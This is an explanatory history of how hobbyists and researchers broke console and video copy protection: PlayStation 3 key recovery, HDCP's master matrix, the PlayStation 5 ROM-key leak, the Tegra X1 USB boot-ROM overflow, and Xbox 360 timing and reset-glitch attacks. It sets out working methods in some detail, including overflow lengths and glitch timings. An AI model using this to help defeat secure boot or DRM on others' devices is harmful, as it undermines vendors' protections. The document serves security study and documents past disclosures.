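The calculation worked for each loader whose AES key the group had extracted, and gave them the private keys for signing games, GameOS and the hypervisor. They did not have the key for metldr, the permanent program that starts the other loaders. Hotz got into metldr separately, and in early January 2011 he published its keys on his website, including the private key, which he had calculated by fail0verflow's method. With that private key, an owner could replace the loaders. A few days later Hotz released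 a modified version of Sony's current system software that let owners install programs they had signed. Sony sued Hotz and members of fail0verflow almost immediately.

Sony issued updates with new keys and used a fresh nonce for each signature, so nobody could calculate the new private keys from the signatures. But millions of existing game discs carried signatures made with the old keys and had to keep working. A vendor in this position can list every genuine program signed with an old key and make the console refuse anything else signed with that key.

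Metldr was permanent, so in March 2011 Sony stopped relying on it and released an update that moved the other loaders into lv0, which bootldr starts. The console's security then depended entirely on bootldr, the one remaining permanent program whose keys were not public. This worked until October 2012, when hobbyists published the keys for lv0, again including the private key. Sony could not revoke lv0 or replace bootldr.

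Owners who had refused Sony's updates could install modified software directly. Others had to open the console and rewrite its flash memory with a hardware programmer. Neither group had to discover anything new. No later update could undo the change, because the permanent loaders in those machines would always accept the old signatures. Sony could still deny these owners its online services.

Sony could fix the flaw only in consoles it had not yet sold. It corrected the permanent loaders in later models, and hobbyists have never been able to use the published keys to install fully modified system software on them. Some owners of those models later ran unsigned code by exploiting errors in the running software, which is a weaker kind of break.

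### HDCP: a secret shared out in pieces

The PlayStation 3's video output used another protection whose master secret became public in 2010, High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP). Intel developed HDCP to encrypt video on the cable between a player and a screen so that nobody can record a perfect copy. Its weakness was in the mathematics rather than in a programming error like Sony's, and cryptographers had described it publicly in 2001.

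Any HDCP player must be able to agree on a secret with any HDCP screen, including models released after the player was made. Signatures and public-key encryption can do this, but they demanded a lot of computation from the cheap chips of the time. HDCP used addition instead. Each device had a 40-bit public number containing exactly 20 ones, and 40 secret keys of 56 bits each. When two devices connected, they exchanged public numbers. Each then added up its own secret keys at the positions where the other's public number had a one. If both devices were genuine, the two sums were the same, and the devices used the result to set up their encryption.

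The sums agreed because the licensing authority had calculated all secret keys from one secret table, or matrix, of 40 rows and 40 columns. Call it *M*. A player whose public number is *x* receives the sum of the rows that *x* selects, and a screen whose public number is *y* receives the sum of the columns that *y* selects. In both devices the final calculation then adds up the entries of *M* where a selected row crosses a selected column:

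(*x*ᵀ*M*)*y* = *x*ᵀ(*My*)

In a version with three rows, suppose the rows of *M* are (1, 4, 2), (3, 0, 5) and (6, 2, 1). A player with public number 110 gets the sum of the first two rows, (4, 4, 7). A screen with public number 011 gets the sum of the last two columns, (6, 5, 3). The player adds its second and third keys, 4 + 7 = 11, and the screen adds its first and second, 6 + 5 = 11.

But each device's keys also reveal something about the matrix. Suppose an attacker opens three players. The one with public number 110 contains the keys (4, 4, 7), the one with 101 contains (7, 6, 3), and the one with 011 contains (9, 2, 6). Adding the first two sets of keys and subtracting the third gives (2, 8, 4), which is twice the first row of the authority's secret matrix. The first row is therefore (1, 4, 2), and the attacker can find the other rows in the same way. With 40 rows, an attacker needs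 about 40 devices. None of their public numbers can be a combination of the others, because a device with such a number would add no new information.

In 2001 Scott Crosby, Ian Goldberg, Robert Johnson and colleagues calculated in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that someone with the keys of 40 suitable devices could recover the master secret in a few seconds, then listen in on any connection, imitate any device and create new keys at will. HDCP had a blacklist for compromised devices, but it could not stop someone who could create new identities that were not on it. In the same year the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson said that he had also broken HDCP but would not publish the details for fear of American copyright law. He estimated that an experienced person would need two weeks, four computers and 50 HDCP screens to recover the master key.

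In September 2010 someone anonymously posted a 40-by-40 matrix of numbers online, with instructions for deriving HDCP device keys from it. Intel tested it within days and confirmed that the keys worked. Nobody has publicly established whether the person recovered the matrix by algebra or got it from an insider. Intel played down the danger, arguing that anyone who wanted to use the matrix would have to build a chip. But in 2011 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum decrypted an HDCP connection with a commercially available FPGA board, at a cost of about €200.

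The nine-year gap is a poor measure of how hard the attack was. Copying a film from the disc was more convenient than recording the enormous stream of uncompressed video on the cable, so few people had a reason to collect keys from dozens of screens. The Swedish cryptographer Rolf Blom had published the general idea behind HDCP's key exchange in the 1980s. His scheme is secure as long as an attacker has keys from fewer devices than a limit the designer chooses. HDCP's designers accepted a limit of 40, which might suit a small closed network, for a product that would go into many millions of homes.

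Intel could not repair the original version of HDCP, because every device in use depended on the published matrix. HDCP 2, a redesign that had already appeared in 2008, uses RSA and AES and has no such matrix. But old and new equipment had to coexist for years, and a vendor whose new players worked with old screens still had to use the old protection for those screens.

### The PlayStation 5 keys of December 2025

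Late on December 31, 2025, keys for the PlayStation 5's boot ROM appeared on a developer wiki and in private chat groups, according to The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026), which said that whoever held the keys would "effectively own the hardware". Harper, in *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak*, wrote that the console had essentially been cracked. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* was more careful and told readers that the leak would not give them a jailbroken console. But it also said both that the boot ROM uses the keys to check that the next program is valid and that hackers could use them to decrypt that program. Notebookcheck also described the keys as codes that verify the bootloader.

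Checking a signature and decrypting a file take different keys. If the posted keys only checked signatures, they were public keys, and publishing them would have done no harm. If they created signatures, they should not have been in the console. *Using Authentication* (2025), part of AMD's manual for its programmable chips, explains that an AES decryption key, by contrast, has to be inside the device and still stay secret.

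The other technical evidence also indicates that the posted keys are decryption keys. Notebookcheck reported that the list included key seeds, which are values a chip uses to derive a working key. Fail0verflow's *PS4 Aux Hax 1* describes how a support chip in the PlayStation 4 put a seed from its firmware's header through AES operations to decrypt the rest of the firmware. That is a different chip in an older console, but it shows that Sony had used the method before. PSDevWiki's *AMD Platform Security Processor* explains that a separate security processor inside the PlayStation 5's main chip runs the boot ROM and manages the console's secret keys, so one would expect to find an AES key there. None of this evidence is a statement from Sony, but no technical source suggests that anyone has Sony's private signing key.

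An owner with only the decryption keys could take the encrypted bootloader from the console's storage, decrypt it and read it. The owner could also change it and encrypt it again. At the next start, the boot ROM would decrypt the altered bootloader, but Sony's signature would no longer match it, and the console would stop booting. Making a new signature requires Sony's private key, which cannot be derived from the decryption keys.

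This reasoning depends on the boot ROM checking a public-key signature. AMD's manual calls AES encryption in its chips "self-authenticating", meaning that a file decrypts correctly only if whoever encrypted it had the key. A device that relied on this alone would accept a forged program from anyone who learned the key, just as the PlayStation 3 accepted homemade service jigs. Published descriptions of the PlayStation 5, including The CyberSec Guru's, agree that its boot ROM also requires Sony's signature.

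Hackers had obtained secret keys from the console before. In November 2021 fail0verflow announced that they had all of the PlayStation 5's symmetric root keys, including one unique to each console, and that they could be obtained with software alone, as TheSixthAxis (2021) reported. Video Games Chronicle's *Hacking group claims to have hit a major PS5 milestone* correctly explained that such keys let hackers decrypt system software and look for errors in it, but that they would still need an error to run their own code. The group answered "No" when asked whether Sony could easily change the keys. Schneier on Security's *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5* (2021) related the case to an older warning about giving people devices that contain secrets the vendor must keep from them. The boot ROM keys belong to an earlier stage of start-up but are the same general kind of secret.

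It is uncertain how someone obtained the keys. On December 27, four days before the posting, a researcher known as thimstar gave a talk about attacking the security processor in AMD chips at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. The abstract, CCC's *Opening pAMDora's box and unleashing a thousand paths* (2025), explains that chips made for a console but with faulty graphics circuits end up on cheap desktop boards. The researcher, who wanted to play custom songs in a music game, had bought such boards to practice on and found at least six flaws that AMD cannot patch. *39c3*, an attendee's account of the conference, mentions that the work included extracting boot ROMs by glitching. In the online discussion *Sony PS5 ROM keys leaked* (gloxkiqcza, 2026), a commenter linked the leak to this kind of attack, in which a glitch puts the chip into a test mode that skips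 the secure start-up and loads code from outside. The timing makes that plausible, but the abstract warns that not every finding carries over to the console, and the suggested link comes from an anonymous comment.

Sony cannot withdraw the keys from consoles it has sold, because they are part of the chip. Tom's Hardware noted that Sony could put new keys into chips it had not yet made. Including spare keys in each chip would not have helped much, since someone who can read one key out of a chip can usually read the others.

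The leak lets attackers read code that Sony had kept secret. They can search the bootloader for mistakes, and can time a glitch more precisely if they know which instruction they want to disturb. Similar access had already been useful elsewhere in the console. *PS5* (2024), a post on the console-hacking site Wololo, reported the release of decrypted firmware for one of the PlayStation 5's support chips, alongside a talk on attacks that ran code on two of those chips by exploiting an obscure firmware bug and a hardware misconfiguration. For the main chip, the most valuable find would be an error in the permanent boot ROM.

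## A permanent flaw in Nvidia's boot ROM: Fusée Gelée and the Nintendo Switch

Hackers found an error of this kind in the Nintendo Switch about ten months after the console's release in March 2017. The Switch runs on the Tegra X1, an Nvidia chip that combines several processors. A small one called the boot processor runs the boot ROM when the power comes on, and the main processor starts later. The error was in the boot ROM's code for USB connections. An owner with a cable, a computer and a piece of wire could use it to run any program before the chip had checked any signatures.

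### Why the chip has a recovery mode

A newly assembled device has nothing in its storage, so the boot ROM is the only program it can run. The factory needs a way to load the first software, and a repair shop needs a way to reload it if the storage becomes corrupted. Nvidia therefore built a USB recovery mode into the boot ROM. In this mode, the device accepts and runs a small program sent over USB, which can then rewrite the storage.

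Katherine Temkin, a member of the hobbyist group ReSwitched, explained in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, her report to Nvidia, that a Tegra chip enters the mode if it finds no valid start-up software, if someone holds down a certain combination of buttons, or if software sets a particular value before a restart. On the Switch, the combination includes a "home" button that the body of the console does not have. Nintendo had connected the button's signal to a pin in the rail for the right-hand controller. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* explains that an owner can bridge the pin to a screw on the rail with a piece of wire.

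On finished products, recovery mode accepts only commands signed with the device maker's key, so entering it should not have helped an attacker. The signing requirement also shuts out honest owners. Nvidia used the Tegra X1 in its own Shield TV media player, and Lu (2022) notes in *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit* that only Nvidia's factories could use recovery mode to revive a dead player. Lu turned to the boot ROM flaw to repair one without Nvidia.

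### A request that states its own length

A computer sends a few standard requests to every USB device it connects to. Each request includes a 16-bit number that sets the maximum length of the reply, up to 65,535 bytes. Under the USB standard, the device must send that many bytes or as many as it has available, whichever is smaller. One standard request is for the status of an endpoint, which is one of the device's data channels, and the correct reply is two bytes long.

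Nvidia's code set the length of this reply to whatever number the computer had sent, then copied that many bytes into a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory. It compared the length of the reply with the length requested only after the copy. This was too late to prevent any damage, and the comparison could not have detected a problem anyway because the two numbers were the same. Temkin found the same mistake in the handling of two other standard requests.

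The excess bytes could do harm because of what lay beyond the buffer. Nvidia's code alternated between two buffers, and the stack came after both of them. The stack is where a program notes, each time it calls a subroutine, the address at which to continue afterwards. The memory for the program arriving over USB began immediately after the stack. Temkin's addresses give these distances:

| Memory region | Distance from the start of the lower buffer, in bytes |
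|---|---|
| Lower USB buffer | 0 |
| Upper USB buffer | 16,384 |
| End of the stack | 45,056 |
| Incoming program, up to 196,608 bytes long | from 45,056 |

The boot ROM stored the two-byte status near the end of the stack, so an oversized copy read past the stack and into the incoming program, which the attacker had supplied. The copy wrote this data into a buffer, ran past the buffer's end and overwrote the stack. Starting from the upper buffer, it takes 28,672 bytes to reach the end of the stack, well below the limit of 65,535.

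An attacker still has to get the program into memory without a valid signature. A recovery command is 680 bytes long, and its first four bytes specify the total length of the data to follow. The boot ROM checks the signature only after all the data has arrived. Temkin's tool sets the length to the maximum, 197,272 bytes, and fills the other 676 bytes of the command with arbitrary values. It then sends the attacker's program but stops before reaching the specified length. While the boot ROM waits for the rest, it still handles standard USB requests, so the tool requests the status of an endpoint and specifies an excessive length. The resulting copy overwrites the return addresses on the stack with the address of the attacker's program, so the boot processor jumps to that program when the current subroutine ends.

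Modern software can defend against such an overflow by putting a test value on the stack to detect overwriting, placing programs at unpredictable addresses, or forbidding the processor to execute data. Nvidia's boot ROM had none of these defenses. Temkin supposes that Nvidia left out the test value to keep the code simple and save limited memory. A shortage of memory had also led to the improvised checks in the original Xbox.

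The flaw is much worse because the attacker's program takes over before the boot ROM blocks access to the keys stored in fuses and to part of its own code. A Tegra chip's boot ROM normally does this before the chip starts the next program. The attacker's program can therefore read the keys and copy out the boot ROM. It can then load anything onto the main processor at the highest level of privilege.

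The attack leaves the console's storage untouched. To use it again after a restart, an owner has to repeat it over USB. The owner can also start the console normally, and fail0verflow pointed out that Nintendo's existing software then had no way to detect earlier uses of the attack.

### Independent discoveries and a leak

Extracting the boot ROM was harder than finding the flaw in it. In *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security*, Roussel-Tarbouriech, Menard and colleagues (2019) describe how their group did both. They extracted the boot ROM by disturbing the voltage of a development kit that used the same chip and that Nvidia sold to the public. They suspected the USB code because fail0verflow had kept the console's USB port out of sight when showing an exploit online. They began writing an emulator, a program that imitates the chip, so that they could test it with random input for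 long periods. Before the emulator was finished, they came across the error while reading the code.

At least four other people or groups found the flaw independently. Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws*, a list maintained by Switch hackers, dates the discovery to January 2018 and credits fail0verflow with finding it first. The main obstacle had been the boot ROM's secrecy, which anyone with a development kit and some skill at glitching could overcome.

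In January 2018 one of the groups, Team Xecuter, which sold modchips for several consoles, announced that it would sell a product that worked on every Switch. In her report, Temkin gave this plan as a reason to publish promptly, because the public would otherwise know less about the flaw than the people selling a way to exploit it. She had agreed with Nvidia to publish on June 15, 2018, or earlier if another group made the flaw public. Fail0verflow had reported the flaw to Google, because many Android devices use Tegra chips, and set a 90-day disclosure deadline of April 25.

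Neither deadline held. According to nswitchnews' *The day flood gates opened for Nintendo* (2018), a hobbyist blog's chronology, someone anonymously published a copy of the boot ROM around April 23. Less than a day later, an anonymous post explained the flaw in a few lines and mocked the groups that had kept it secret. Temkin released her report and her tool, Fusée Gelée (French for "frozen rocket"), and fail0verflow released its own tool, ShofEL2. By April 24, every Switch owner could download free tools for the attack that Team Xecuter had planned to sell.

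Temkin told The Register (*I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one*) that once an unpatchable exploit circulates, even in underground forums, malicious users can build on it, so everyone else should know the details too. Nvidia declined to comment to The Register. An embargo normally gives a vendor time to prepare an update. No update could fix the boot ROM in a Switch already sold, so the months of embargo mainly gave Nintendo a chance to protect consoles still in the factory.

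### Repairs in the factory

Nvidia had provided a way to correct small errors in the boot ROM without making a new chip. Switchbrew's *Fuses* explains that a manufacturer can burn correction data into the chip's fuses. Each time the chip starts, the boot ROM loads the data into a circuit that substitutes new values when the boot processor reads certain parts of the ROM. Temkin recommended using this feature, known as an ipatch, to limit the length of USB replies.

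The method works only before a console leaves the factory, because one of the last production steps is to burn a fuse that blocks access to the fuses holding the patches. Temkin defended this restriction in a passage quoted by Kotaku Australia. If consoles could still be patched after sale, she argued, anyone with a powerful enough exploit could install their own patches and permanently bypass the start-up checks. She was right about the danger, but the restriction also meant that Nvidia's error could not be fixed in any console already sold.

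In July 2018 a Switch hacker, SciresM, reported that some new consoles in shops resisted Fusée Gelée. Orland (2018) noted in *Nintendo reportedly rolling out new, more hack-resistant Switch hardware* that these units came with system version 4.1.0, which had been out of date since March. Nintendo had therefore probably patched them before the flaw became public, acting on the hackers' warning. The company did not respond to Orland's request for comment.

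TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units* put the number of vulnerable consoles at nearly 20 million. It also wrongly suggested that updating them to version 5 would protect them; the attack takes place before any of Nintendo's software runs. The software version did matter for the newly patched units. Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018) explained that version 4.1.0 had other flaws that owners could exploit until they installed an update.

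The patched units were a stopgap until Nintendo moved to a revised Tegra X1, code-named Mariko, with a corrected boot ROM. According to Switchbrew, the revision also fixed a separate boot ROM error in which the chip wrote unchecked values to unchecked addresses when it woke from sleep. Hackers had to use other methods, including glitching, to get into these later consoles.

### Trying to win back consoles already sold

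Nintendo also tried to regain control of the vulnerable consoles through updates. The Tegra X1 contains a separate security processor whose secrets stayed hidden even from someone who had taken over the boot processor. A program needs a valid signature to use those secrets, and the hackers could not produce one.

Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues describe how hackers got around the protection in system version 6.2.0, released in November 2018. This version required a new key that only a signed program on the security processor could compute. Before the key became available, the program halted the boot processor and forced it to continue with Nintendo's own code. The hackers had to run the program to get the key, and they could not alter it because they could not sign it. But they still controlled the unit that translated the security processor's memory addresses. They used it to redirect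 that processor's reads and writes to memory of their choice, so the commands meant to seize the boot processor had no effect, and the hackers collected the key.

In version 7.0.0, Nintendo changed the key again and had the security processor bypass the address translation. The developers of Atmosphère, a modified version of the Switch's system software, then ran Nintendo's new program unaltered but gave it a forged program to start next. The security processor accepted the forgery because it verified the next program with AES, which uses the same key for checking a program as for forging one. Sony's service jigs for the PlayStation 3 had the same weakness. According to Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues, the security processor had only a few dozen kilobytes of memory, which left little room for public-key signatures.

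One of the security processor's signed programs also copied data without properly checking its length, much as the boot ROM had. Nintendo could ship a corrected version, but according to Switchbrew, nobody can revoke the old signature without new hardware, so attackers can always load the flawed version. Hackers had to spend time and effort getting around these updates, but each update relied on parts of the chip that an attacker could still manipulate. Nintendo had a more dependable sanction in banning hacked consoles from its online services.

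### Closing the way in

Google's Pixel C tablet and Nvidia's Shield also used the Tegra X1 (SiliconANGLE, 2018), and Temkin believed that the flaw affected all Tegra chips released before the Tegra X2.

Cisco used the Tegra X1 in its Webex Room video-conferencing systems. In an advisory dated June 20, Cisco (2018) announced a software update that permanently disabled recovery mode on these products. The boot ROM still contained the error, but an attacker could no longer reach it. Reinstalling older software would not restore the mode, which suggests that the update burned a fuse, although Cisco did not explain its method. Systems managed through Cisco's cloud received the update automatically the next time they were online.

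A permanent flaw in silicon therefore doesn't have to remain exploitable. But then nobody can recover a device over USB if its storage becomes corrupted, which a company with its own repair service may find acceptable.

It is unclear whether Nintendo could have done the same. According to Switchbrew, the production fuse in a finished Switch lets software burn only a small group of other fuses, and the one needed may not be among them. Cisco's customers also wanted the protection, an advantage no technical measure could have given Nintendo. An intruder with access to a device in a meeting room might exploit the flaw, so customers had good reason to install the update. A Switch owner who wanted to run homebrew could refuse such an update, or use the exploit to load a modified version that didn't burn the fuse. A vendor whose adversary is the owner would have to disable recovery mode before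 selling the device.

Other companies decided the flaw was not worth fixing. Toradex's *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018), a notice from a maker of small computer modules, listed four product lines with older Tegra chips as possibly affected and announced no plans to act. Toradex reasoned that an attacker needed physical access and that the flaw mattered only to customers who used secure start-up. The need for physical access hinders a stranger attacking a machine in a locked cabinet, but it does not hinder Switch owners, who already have the console.

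### Recovery modes in later Nvidia chips

Nvidia had corrected this error in the Tegra X2, released in 2016. But in December 2025, at the Chaos Communication Congress, the researcher Elise Amber Katze described a different flaw in that chip's USB recovery mode. *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain and breaking some Tesla* reports that this flaw is also in the boot ROM, affects every Tegra X2 and cannot be patched.

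Katze's project began when Magic Leap shut down the servers that its older headsets needed for activation, which left the headsets almost useless. Katze first found errors in a later start-up program, whose source code Nvidia had published, and then used fault injection on a development kit to copy out the boot ROM. The new flaw was harder to exploit than the one in the Tegra X1, because Katze could see memory only through the USB controller. The exploit also worked on the computers that Tesla installed in its cars for versions 2 and 2.5 of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

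Nvidia also designs the leading AI chips, though the Tegra flaws are not direct evidence about the boot code in those products. An experienced chip designer shipped a permanent error in the recovery code of each of two successive Tegra generations, and the second error remained unpublished for nine years. Anyone assessing an AI chip that must resist its owner would therefore want to know whether it has a recovery mode, what that mode accepts before it checks a signature, and whether the factory can disable that mode.

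Whether a flaw can be fixed also depends on where it is in the start-up chain. In February 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) warned of a flaw in the recovery mode of Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin and IGX Orin, computers for robots and industrial machines. An attacker with physical access could use it to load untrusted code, as on the Switch. But this flaw was in replaceable firmware that runs after the boot ROM, so Nvidia fixed it with an update.

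## Timing and reset-glitch attacks on the Xbox 360

Hackers got past the Xbox 360's start-up checks by attacking comparisons that later programs in the boot chain made correctly, rather than by finding an error like the one in the Switch's boot ROM. In 2007 they measured how long one comparison took, and in 2011 they disturbed the processor while it was making another.

### A way back to flawed software

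Two early versions of the Xbox 360's system software, 4532 and 4548, had a hypervisor flaw that let owners run unsigned code. Microsoft fixed it in an update, and owners who had installed the update wanted to return to the earlier versions. The console's version fuses blocked this because each update burned some of them, and the console would not start if a matching counter in flash memory fell behind.

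An owner could rewrite the flash memory, so Microsoft also had to protect the counter. It used an HMAC for this, as Benadjila and Renard (2015) describe in *Stratégies de défense et d'attaque*, a paper from the French cybersecurity agency. The console computed the HMAC from the counter, the secret key in its processor and part of the loader, and kept 16 of the 20 bytes in flash. At the next start it repeated the calculation and compared the result with the stored bytes. Microsoft could not cover the stored value with its RSA signature because, as Harrison and colleagues point out, the value was different on every console.

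An owner who raised the counter therefore needed a new HMAC, and computing it required the console's secret key. But the owner could read the key only by running unsigned code, which required the old software.

### Guessing one byte at a time

The loader compared the stored value with the computed one byte by byte and stopped at the first difference, so a wrong first byte ended the comparison sooner than a wrong second byte. Free60's *Timing Attack*, a page on a hobbyist wiki, gives the difference as about 2,200 microseconds. During start-up the processor also showed its progress as codes on diagnostic pins, which the hackers used to decide when to start and stop timing.

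An attacker begins with 16 zero bytes and tries the 256 possible values of the first byte until the comparison takes longer. The attacker keeps that value and moves on to the second byte. The whole search takes at most

16 × 256 = 4,096

guesses, and about 2,048 on average. If the comparison had revealed nothing until all 16 bytes were right, the attacker would have faced up to 256¹⁶ = 2¹²⁸ combinations, a number with 39 digits. Adding a byte to the value would multiply that number by 256, but it would add only 256 guesses to the timing attack.

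A hacker known as arnezami found the weakness, and another, robinsod, built the equipment. A microcontroller measured the time, and a modchip called Infectus wrote each new guess to the flash memory. One guess took about two seconds, so an average search took about 68 minutes, close to the hour and ten minutes that Free60 reports as normal. In August, Hackaday's *New XBox 360 Downgrade Hack* (2007) described a proof of concept that had revived a dead console. Robinsod released the full method the next month, according to Hackaday's *Timing Attack XBox 360 Kernel Downgrade* (2007).

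With the right value in place, the console started the software version it shipped with. The owner could then install one of the two flawed versions from a disc, exploit the flaw with a modified game, start Linux and read the secret key. With the key, the owner could compute valid HMACs and switch between Microsoft's versions at will, but could not modify them, because the boot ROM still required Microsoft's signature.

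A safe comparison checks every byte, even after finding a difference. For example, it can compute *a* ⊕ *b* for each pair of bytes and combine the results into a total that is zero only if all the pairs match. This takes the same time whichever byte is wrong. Microsoft put a corrected loader into new consoles, beginning with a revision called Falcon, but its autumn 2007 update left the older consoles vulnerable.

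Arnezami at first thought that Microsoft could never repair those consoles, because an attacker could always reinstall the original loader. A hacker called tmbinc replied that Microsoft could revoke that loader by burning a fuse in a separate row. Owners of early consoles could prevent this by removing a single resistor, which cut off the voltage needed to burn a fuse. Tmbinc warned that a console modified this way might not start after the next update until its owner restored the old flash memory contents.

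### A pulse too short to reset

By 2011 Microsoft had blocked this route as well. The start-up code contained hashes of the two flawed hypervisor versions and would not load them, and hackers knew of no other usable flaw in the hypervisor. A hacker known as GliGli then found a way to run unsigned code without such a flaw, and explained it in Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*.

Before the first loader starts the next one, it computes the next loader's hash and compares it with a stored hash. The reset-glitch attack targeted this comparison. GliGli found that a very short pulse on the processor's reset line during the comparison could make it return a match without resetting the processor. The first loader then started whatever program the attacker had put in flash memory.

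At full speed, the processor executes instructions too quickly for a cheap circuit to hit the right one, but the hacker cjak had found a signal on the board that slows the processor by a factor of 128. GliGli's measurements and the processor's normal speed of 3.2 GHz imply that the slowed processor ran at about 8 MHz, or one cycle every 120 nanoseconds. A 100-nanosecond pulse was therefore shorter than one cycle, but would have lasted about a hundred cycles at the usual start-up speed.

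GliGli used a small programmable chip that read the diagnostic pins. When the pins showed the code for the step before the comparison, the chip slowed the processor. It started counting when the comparison began, sent the pulse about 62% of the way through, and then restored the normal speed. GliGli had found the right moment by sending pulses at random times until one worked, then trying times close to it. The success rate followed a bell-shaped curve, so the average of 20 or 30 successful times gave the best setting.

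A pulse succeeded about 25% of the time. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the average number of attempts is

1/*p* = 1/0.25 = 4

and the chance that *n* attempts in a row all fail is 0.75*ⁿ*. That is 24% for five attempts, 6% for ten and 1% for sixteen. Normally the console gave up after five failed starts and displayed an error, which would have ended almost a quarter of sessions before they began. But this limit was part of the firmware of the system management controller, a small separate processor that handles power and buttons, and the console did not check a signature on that firmware. GliGli changed it to restart the console indefinitely. In most cases unsigned code then started in less than 30 seconds, although it could take a few minutes.

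The slimmer model required changes. GliGli's group could not find the slowdown signal on its board, so they sent commands to the chip that generated the processor's clock and shortened the pulse to 20 nanoseconds. Microsoft had also split the first loader in two and encrypted the second part with a key derived from the console's own secret key. The cipher was RC4, as on the original Xbox, so anyone who knew both an encrypted byte and the original could calculate the byte of the key stream:

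*k* = *c* ⊕ *p*

The hackers already had the loader from older consoles and guessed correctly that the new second part began with the same instructions. This let them encrypt a tiny program of their own and use it to copy out the secret key.

### Why sound cryptography did not help

The boot ROM verified Microsoft's signature on the genuine first loader. That loader correctly computed the hash of the attacker's program, which did not match the stored hash. Nobody had forged a signature or found two programs with the same hash. But the processor still had to act on the mismatch. The comparison produces zero if the hashes match and another number if they differ, and a later instruction tests for zero.

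Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details*, by an engineer with many years of experience modifying these consoles, shows more exactly which instructions the pulse affects. In the engineer's experiments, the pulse disturbed arithmetic instructions, including one that copies a number from one processor register to another, but not the instructions that compare two numbers or choose what to run next. A zero replaced the correct result, and the loader treated the zero as a match.

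A hash ten times as long would have failed in the same way, because the outcome would still have been one number in one register. The fixed-time comparison that stops the timing attack would not have stopped the reset glitch, since it also uses zero to mean success. The mathematical guarantees of a signature or a hash apply to files and do not ensure that a processor executes the check as written when its owner controls the clock and the reset line.

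### Countermeasures and replies

Microsoft first changed the loader by adding random delays, which made the timing of the comparison unpredictable, and by repeating the checks, so that one pulse was not enough. These changes protected the new loader, but hackers found ways to go back to the old ones. On slim consoles, the first part of the loader never checked the fuses, so Microsoft could not use them to revoke it. Hackers also used a factory version of the loader. It had a genuine signature, but according to Positive Labs, it decrypted the next part with a key of all zeros, so an owner did not need the console's own key.

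Microsoft then removed the circuit board traces that led to the processor's diagnostic pins, to deprive modchips of their timing signal. But the pins still worked, and they were in the outermost row of contacts under the processor. Sellers soon offered a plastic frame that fitted around the processor and touched the diagnostic pins with spring-loaded ones. Microsoft also moved the clock generator into the southbridge. Hackers worked out how to send commands to it there and added an oscillator to their modchips.

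The last board revision, code-named Winchester, ended the attack because Microsoft disabled the diagnostic signals themselves. Earlier revisions had removed only the wires, which slowed hackers, but they could always reconnect a signal that the processor still produced. According to Positive Labs, Microsoft also disabled the slowdown signal and the external clock input on retail consoles. Harrison and colleagues report that some hackers suspect the processor also filtered out short reset pulses, but this is speculation. Benadjila and Renard date Winchester to 2014, about nine years after the console's launch and three years after GliGli's attack.

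Microsoft could not make this change in consoles it had already sold, and hackers kept improving the attack on those. They called it the reset glitch hack, or RGH, and numbered its main variants:

| Variant | How the processor slows down | Slowdown factor | What sends the pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGH1 | slowdown signal | 128 | modchip |
| RGH2 | commands to the clock generator | about 3 | modchip |
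| RGH1.2 | slowdown signal, just before the comparison | 128 on older consoles, 640 on slim ones | modchip |
| RGH3 | slowdown signal and clock commands together | higher than either alone | the console's own management controller |

An update gave the older consoles a split loader too, and hackers relied on RGH2 for almost six years. Owners often waited several minutes for a successful start. The engineer at Positive Labs later measured the clock that RGH2 produced and found that it fluctuated, which disrupted the timing. The strong slowdown signal still worked on older consoles. Hackers had believed that slim consoles lacked it until someone posted detailed circuit diagrams online and Josh Davidson found the signal in the diagrams. Hackers could use it by soldering a wire to a tiny plated hole in the board.

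The engineer then eliminated the modchip by using the management controller, which was already connected to the reset line and whose firmware still had no signature check. The controller's shortest pulse lasted 83 nanoseconds (four cycles at 48 MHz), so the engineer combined both methods of slowing the processor. A custom loader of only 144 bytes shortened the wait for the hash calculation. Years after Microsoft stopped changing the console, owners now needed only modified firmware and a few wires and resistors to attack it. Slim consoles usually started unsigned code at the first attempt, although this method, RGH3, did not work on the two oldest revisions.

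### The same method on Nvidia's chips

Giller (2015), in *Implementing Electrical Glitching Attacks*, compares the Xbox 360 attack to a disturbance of the clock. Giller also notes that briefly lowering the supply voltage causes more predictable errors, while raising it can easily destroy the chip. Voltage glitches exposed the boot ROM of the Switch's Tegra X1, and Lu (2019), in *Glitching a $20k Piece of History*, recalls using them to get the boot code of a PlayStation Vita, Sony's handheld console.

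In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) tested the Tegra X1's successor, the Tegra X2, to see whether the X1 was an unlucky exception. They found that the X2's boot ROM contained a hidden loader that Nvidia used for testing. The loader accepted a program over a serial line and ran it with the highest privileges after checking only a simple checksum. In chips that Nvidia sold, the boot ROM read the fuses and skipped this loader, so the researchers needed to disrupt that one decision.

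The researchers removed the capacitors that steadied the processor's supply voltage and soldered on a transistor that could connect the supply to ground. An FPGA board switched the transistor on for about 11.3 microseconds at a chosen moment after each reset. At first they knew only that the right moment came within 172 milliseconds. In steps of 20 nanoseconds, that meant 8.6 million possibilities, and one pass through them would take about eight and a half days. They then found a signal that always began after the fuse check, 4.42 milliseconds into the start-up. This cut the possibilities to 221,000 and the time for a pass to about eight minutes.

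After roughly eight hours, the hidden loader had responded twice. The researchers narrowed the search to a window of 50 microseconds around those successes, and from then on the attack usually took less than two seconds. They copied out the whole boot ROM and the keys, and used them to decrypt the next start-up program. They argued that because the glitch was so quick, an attacker could build a small circuit into a device to repeat it at every startup. Products with the chip included Tesla's Autopilot computers and Mercedes-Benz dashboard systems.

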